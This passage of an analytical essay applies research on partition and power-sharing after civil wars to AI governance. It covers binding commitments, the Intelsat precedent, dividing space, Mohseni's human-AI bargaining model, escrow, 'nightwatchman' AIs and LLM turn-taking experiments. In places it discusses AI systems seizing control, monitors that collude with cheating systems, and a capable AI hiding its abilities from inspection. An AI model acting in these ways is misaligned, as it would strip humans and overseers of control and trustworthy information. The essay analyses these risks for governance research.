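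Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl tried to correct for this by matching each of their clear cases of partition with a similar war that ended differently. Peace was about 33 percentage points less likely after partition, but this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The matches were far from perfect, and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl do not claim to have found partition's true effect.

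Research on power-sharing has a similar selection problem. Hartzell and Hoddie studied only wars that ended in a negotiated deal, so their results can't show whether sharing does better than partition. Rivals who agree to share power in four areas may also have trusted each other more from the start than rivals who share it in one. Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig address selection in *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022), using worldwide data on ethnic groups. They find that groups with a share of central government are less likely to rebel. They also argue that simple comparisons understate the benefit, because governments often share power with the groups they most fear.

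### What survives, and what could settle the rest

South Africa and Guatemala both ended ethnic wars without partition, so Kaufmann's claim that mixed states cannot recover from such wars is too strong. The opposite claim, that partition makes another war more likely, is unproven. In Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's data, only 4 of 49 separatist wars, however they ended, restarted within two years. At that rate, about one of 12 partitions would be followed by another war even if partition had no effect, so even if partition always prevented another war, 12 cases could hardly show it.

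Partition may still work where it separates the groups almost completely, as Kaufmann and, later, the political scientist Carter Johnson have argued. Very few partitions have done so, and most of those that did had other help. Turkey's army protects northern Cyprus, and India separates Pakistan from Bangladesh.

Longer follow-up would help, because two years is too short to judge a partition. South Sudan became independent from Sudan in July 2011 and began its own civil war in December 2013, so a two-year test would miss that war by five months. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl list Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-held region of Azerbaijan, as a clear partition. It stayed separate for 26 years after the ceasefire of 1994, until Azerbaijan retook part of it in 2020 and the rest in 2023, when almost all the Armenians fled. A study that followed every settlement for 30 years could also show whether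 power-sharing governments become less prone to deadlock as they age.

Researchers would also have to count harm in other countries. Fearon's *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004) warns that if major powers grant statehood to groups whose wars are violent enough, other groups will have a reason to start wars of their own. Fearon also thinks case-by-case partition would weaken the understanding among major powers that none of them changes borders by force. The recognition of Croatia and Bosnia may have encouraged Kosovo's rebels, but there is still little evidence that partition spreads war to other countries.

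The most useful new data would be maps of who lived in each village before and after a war. Researchers could use them to test Kaufmann's central claim, that fighting returns where the groups remain mixed. They should also fix their definitions before looking at the outcomes, so that they don't classify a case such as Croatia knowing which answer would help their side. They should count the people who die or lose their homes during the separation itself, since a measure that starts later would leave out the killing in India in 1947 and make that partition look like a success.

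## Do these precedents carry over to AI agents and the long-term future?

Some researchers want governments to agree now on how they will share a world transformed by AI. The stake would be larger than any province or throne, because whoever first built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might be able to overpower everyone else and decide who gets the resources of other star systems. Such power looks indivisible, since a party that held most of it could use it to take the rest.

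### Agreeing before anyone has won

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that rivals should make binding commitments while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it develops superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both could accept this arrangement, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20% chance of having everything.

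That is true only if extra resources matter less to those who already have a lot. If the value of a share rises with its square root, and having everything is worth 100, a sure 20% is worth about 45 and a 20% chance of everything is worth only 20. If value rises in proportion to the share, both are worth 20. A leader who wants to spread one ideology as widely as possible may value resources in this second way, and would then need another reason to accept a share, such as avoiding the damage a race would do.

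Overconfidence also makes a deal harder to reach. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, racing seems worth 70 to each. An equal split is worth 71 by the square-root rule, so they would only just agree, but 50 by the proportional rule, so they would race.

The superpowers gave up any claim to the Moon at a similar moment, but the United States lost almost nothing by keeping that promise. The winner of a race to superintelligence would give up half of everything, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it would no longer have a reason to share. Their proposal therefore depends on making the promise binding. They expect AI to help by providing new ways to enforce treaties and to check compliance without exposing other secrets.

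### Intelsat's temporary rules

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent in which a leading state gave up some control on schedule. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically useful mental work. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build one alone, but in 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

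The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40% and began to move management away from an American company.

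Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests a similar time limit for the first international AGI project, since people could design better rules later with AI's help. It also proposes fixed voting weights, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill adds that new institutions of this kind should need reauthorization after a set period.

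The satellite precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States wanted goodwill during the Cold War, needed other countries to accept ground stations, and could not overpower its partners by running the satellites. *AGI and World Government* itself warns that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, able to disarm every other military. Its leading member could then ignore the date for new talks and keep running the computers even after a reauthorization clause had ended the project's legal authority.

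Forethought notes that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. Intelsat is therefore a better guide to the early years of an AGI project, when the allies could still withhold something it needed, than to the later ones. Any renegotiation would have to happen in those early years.

### Dividing space in haste

Other proposals would settle who gets which parts of space. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and people receive permanent property rights in space in the epilogue. One reader estimated each person's share at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe.

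People could sell their shares, so many galaxies might end up with those who were already rich when AGI arrived. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this inequality would matter far more than owning a bigger house, because a thousand galaxies could support about a thousand times as many years of life as one. It compares the plan to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union, when many people sold their vouchers cheaply and a few buyers gained control. It proposes either banning sales or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest for later rounds. The scenario's authors have also raised the idea of releasing 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

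Releasing space in stages would leave most of it unowned for a long time, much as the Antarctic Treaty leaves ownership open. But those who do well in the first round could use their gains to control the next. A commenter also pointed out that people could copy themselves to win later rounds, which is the same problem that digital citizens raise.

Spain and Portugal divided a barely known world in June 1494, 15 months after Columbus returned from his first voyage. The Treaty of Tordesillas drew a line down the Atlantic and gave new lands to the west to Spain and those to the east to Portugal. It set no boundary on the far side of the globe, and the two kingdoms later quarrelled over the Moluccas, or Spice Islands, until Portugal paid Spain to give up its claim in 1529. France and England ignored the line, and the people already living in the Americas had no part in the talks. A treaty dividing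 space today could have all the same problems, and most of the people it affected would not yet have been born.

A permanent division could also preserve beliefs that would otherwise change. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious war, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change within a few centuries. A third answered that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful forever. Fixing beliefs in this way matters for any shared settlement, because changing goals can help end a dispute. Makarios, for example, gave up on union with Greece within a decade of Cyprus's independence.

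*On owning galaxies* raises the more basic objection that expecting today's property rights to survive superintelligence shows a lack of imagination. Whether they survive depends on what could make the strongest party respect them.

### When one side no longer needs the other

Many human settlements lasted partly because of conditions that AI may remove. The rivals were fairly equal, or outside powers could punish whoever broke the deal. Events also moved slowly enough for governments to adjust, as Italy and Yugoslavia did during Trieste's seven years under military rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, Trieste's seven years would have been about eight months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

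Human rulers also die, which limits how long they can enjoy a province or throne they have seized. An AI agent might last indefinitely and care more about later turns, but that patience does little to protect a rotation. In the earlier handover calculation, a party that valued each later term at 90% of the one before would refuse to leave if its chance of success was above 57%. If it valued each later term at 99% of the one before, the threshold would fall to about 51%, because patience also makes permanent office more valuable.

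*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens when AI becomes far more capable than humans. Humanity and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The AI has its own goal and may also care about human welfare, to a degree Mohseni calls its alignment. It depends on humans to the extent that its output would fall without their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Mohseni asks whether humans end up better off than before AI, when they had all the resources but could do less with them.

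The main theorem is that an AI that does not care about humans at all will leave them as well off as before only if they have enough leverage. Their leverage is the output the AI would lose without their cooperation, plus the damage they could do to it if bargaining failed. This total, as a fraction of the AI's output, must exceed the share of resources that humans need.

For example, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need only 20% of them to be as well off as before. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without humans is better off leaving them that 20%. If it becomes more independent and would lose only 10%, it will give up at most 10%. If humans could also do damage equal to 15% of its output, it would give up as much as 25%, which is enough again. But if its output then grew tenfold and the possible damage stayed the same, the damage would equal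 only 1.5% of its output, and humans could no longer secure 20%.

Even an AI that needs humans may not leave them better off. A strong enough bargainer could give them just enough to keep them working, because bargaining guarantees each side no more than it would get if the talks failed.

Once the AI no longer needs humans, humans have to rely on its alignment. Suppose they still need a fifth of the resources. For them to get it, the AI must give human welfare at least 76% of the weight in its decisions if its output from holding everything is 10 on the model's scale, and at least 97% if that output is 100. The exact percentages depend on the units, and the required weight need not keep rising with output if the AI's demand for resources has a limit or if humans need fewer resources as technology improves.

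The model also includes the commitment problem. If humans expect a worse deal once the AI is stronger, they will stop its development while they can, even if continuing could have benefited both sides. A binding promise made beforehand would avoid this loss. Mohseni therefore wants ways to make such promises binding in place while humans still have leverage, but warns that the promise must bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it.

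Mohseni assumes, without showing, that AI will become less dependent on humans and harder for them to hurt. The model also leaves out rotation and mostly treats humanity and AI as one party each. It is much less informative about a bargain between two equally capable AI agents, or between two states that each have powerful AI. An AI that wanted nothing humans have could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this, but notes that an AI with open-ended goals would compete for land and energy even without a war.

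In Andorra, the risk of trouble with Spain helped protect the bishop of Urgell from France, which suggests that the weaker party need not supply the deterrent itself. Humans could be in a similar position if several AI systems of comparable strength all had reason to defend a settlement. Mohseni would reply that humans would then depend on whether those systems care about them.

### Can software keep its promises?

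AI agents may have ways to bind themselves that kings and parties lacked. One is escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit from each side and returns it only if that side keeps the agreement. A program could do this automatically for digital assets. Losing a large enough deposit would be the kind of penalty that made refusal pointless in the handover calculation.

Escrow can secure ordinary bargains between agents, but not a bargain over who controls everything, because the winner would also control the escrow. Suppose an agent holds half of a stake worth 100 and has a 90% chance of seizing all of it, but would lose its half if it failed. Attempting the seizure has an expected value of 90, compared with 50 for keeping its half, so the certain loss of a deposit worth more than 40 would deter it. If a successful seizure also let the agent recover its deposit, it would lose the deposit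 only 10% of the time, and the deposit would have to be worth more than 400, four times the whole stake.

Courts could enforce some bargains too. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI rights for human safety* that humans should let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. Each side would then gain from repeated trade and have less reason to attack first. Mohseni objects that this works only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the contract. Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument AIs so capable that they need nothing from humans.

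In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studies how binding agreements grow when smaller groups can join larger ones. The main example is countries linking their carbon markets. Forming an agreement takes everyone's consent, but any member may leave. Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everybody, once reached, will last because, roughly, anyone who would want to leave it would have done better not to sign.

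Reaching such an agreement is harder. Heitzig proves that the players will reach one if there are three of them, if they care little about the future, or if disputes over shares are small compared with the gains from cooperating. In other cases, it is not known whether they could keep forming and dissolving partial agreements for ever.

Faster negotiators may make this worse. If a global agreement is worth 365 units a year, a day's delay loses 1 unit, but a one-second round of bargaining loses only about 0.00001. Automated negotiators would therefore lose almost nothing by rejecting one more offer in the hope of a larger share.

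The result about lasting agreements is also only limited reassurance, because payoffs in the model depend only on which agreements are in force, so no party grows stronger over time or seizes the whole stake. The model also allows unlimited side payments. Heitzig says that without them, full agreements would still last but would be much less certain to form. Payments may well not be enough when the stake is indivisible. For example, offers of money hardened opposition among Israelis and Palestinians.

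### An enforcer on every probe

Distance makes these problems worse in space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines a deal between someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy. If one cheats, the other will not find out for about two million years. Forethought therefore proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short list of rules wherever the craft settled.

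The nightwatchman would protect property and prevent anyone from destroying the universe or causing vast suffering. It would have to stay stronger than everyone else in the colony, and it would let no new spacecraft leave without a copy of itself. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves, and could ask it to enforce their contracts with other star systems. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar system for the nearer term, as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China to avoid a race.

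This would address the problem Cyprus had with its guarantors. The nightwatchman would always be present, and its designers could try to give it no interest in the territory. But settlers could not remove one that went wrong, whereas Tangier's protecting powers eventually agreed to leave. The risks Forethought lists include locking in bad rules, extensive surveillance, and a fault shared by every copy. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless designers could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

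Using different designs across colonies is safer if a flaw ruins only one colony, but much more dangerous if one rogue colony could destroy all the others. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all fail. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 63%.

In Mohseni's model, AI systems that police one another may fail to stop cheating. Suppose that well-behaved systems leave humans a fifth of their resources, while cheats keep everything and grow faster. If monitors catch 80% of cheats and take half of their resources, the average penalty is 40%, and cheats die out. But if the monitors come from the same population and half of them are cheats too, the penalty falls to 20%. Once cheats make up more than half of the population, they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors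 from outside the population they watch. Similarly, the presiding arbitrator in the Brčko dispute was an outsider whom neither party had appointed.

### Do language models take turns?

The experiments so far mostly test whether language models can work out how to take turns. The usual game is Battle of the Sexes, in which two players score 10 and 7 if both choose the first player's favourite option, 7 and 10 if both choose the second player's, and nothing if they choose differently. If they alternate between the two options, each can average 8.5 per round.

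In 2023 Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option where people usually learn to alternate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in 1,420 games of the same kind. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate agreement when the players could not exchange messages, and improved only slightly when they could. The measure counts any matching choice as success, so it can't distinguish taking turns from one player always getting its way.

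*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a clearer test with four small models. In one game, Snowdrift, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player scores 1 and the other scores 5. Players who take turns being the only cooperator therefore average 3 each.

| Without messages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Granite 3.3 8B |
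|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both players switched every round | 583 of 600 | 526 of 599 |
| Of these, pairs that switched in step | 88.2% | 79.7% |
| Of these, pairs that took turns | 11.8% | 20.3% |

In most pairs, both players cooperated in one round and both refused in the next, which looked like taking turns but averages only 1.5. Messages did help here. Across all the models and games, a non-binding sentence before each round cut switching from 63.8% to 18.9% and increased cooperation. But the players settled on steady cooperation, which is impossible when only one party can hold the stake.

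Models also have trouble agreeing on who goes first. According to *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents often adopted an arbitrary signal and treated it as the only natural choice, although their partners read it differently. Telling them that the other player was the same model made coordination worse. Agents that had settled on using an order often disagreed about what it was. Designers who want copies of one model to share something should therefore write down the rota rather than expect the copies to think of the same one.

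The leading systems of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small models, and may well do better. These games, like the human experiments with fishing spots and roads, didn't let a player use its turn to keep the prize for good, so they provide little evidence about handing over power.

### Which conditions would AI agents have?

The table compares conditions that helped human settlements with what AI agents could expect.

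| Condition | Human example | Would AI agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the deal costs more than it gains | Andorra | Only while others' power to punish keeps up with the strongest agent |
| Rivals of similar strength | Colombia's two parties | Perhaps between AI agents of the same generation, but not between humans and far more capable AI |
| An outsider able to enforce the deal | Burundi | Governments could do it at first; later it might take another AI, which humans would have to trust |
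| A large penalty for refusing to hand over | Brčko | Yes, through escrow, unless the agent could overpower the escrow holder |
| Inspection | Antarctica | Partly: agents could open their records, but a capable AI might hide its abilities |
| Time to adjust | Trieste | Probably not, if AI speeds up events as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect |
| Goals that can change | Cyprus after 1968 | Uncertain, since AI could also help people or agents keep the same goals for ever |
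| Something of one's own to return to | Malaysia's state thrones | Yes, if designers reserve computing power or other resources for each agent |
| A clear order of turns | Malaysia | Yes, if someone writes it down; models tested so far often fail to agree on one themselves |
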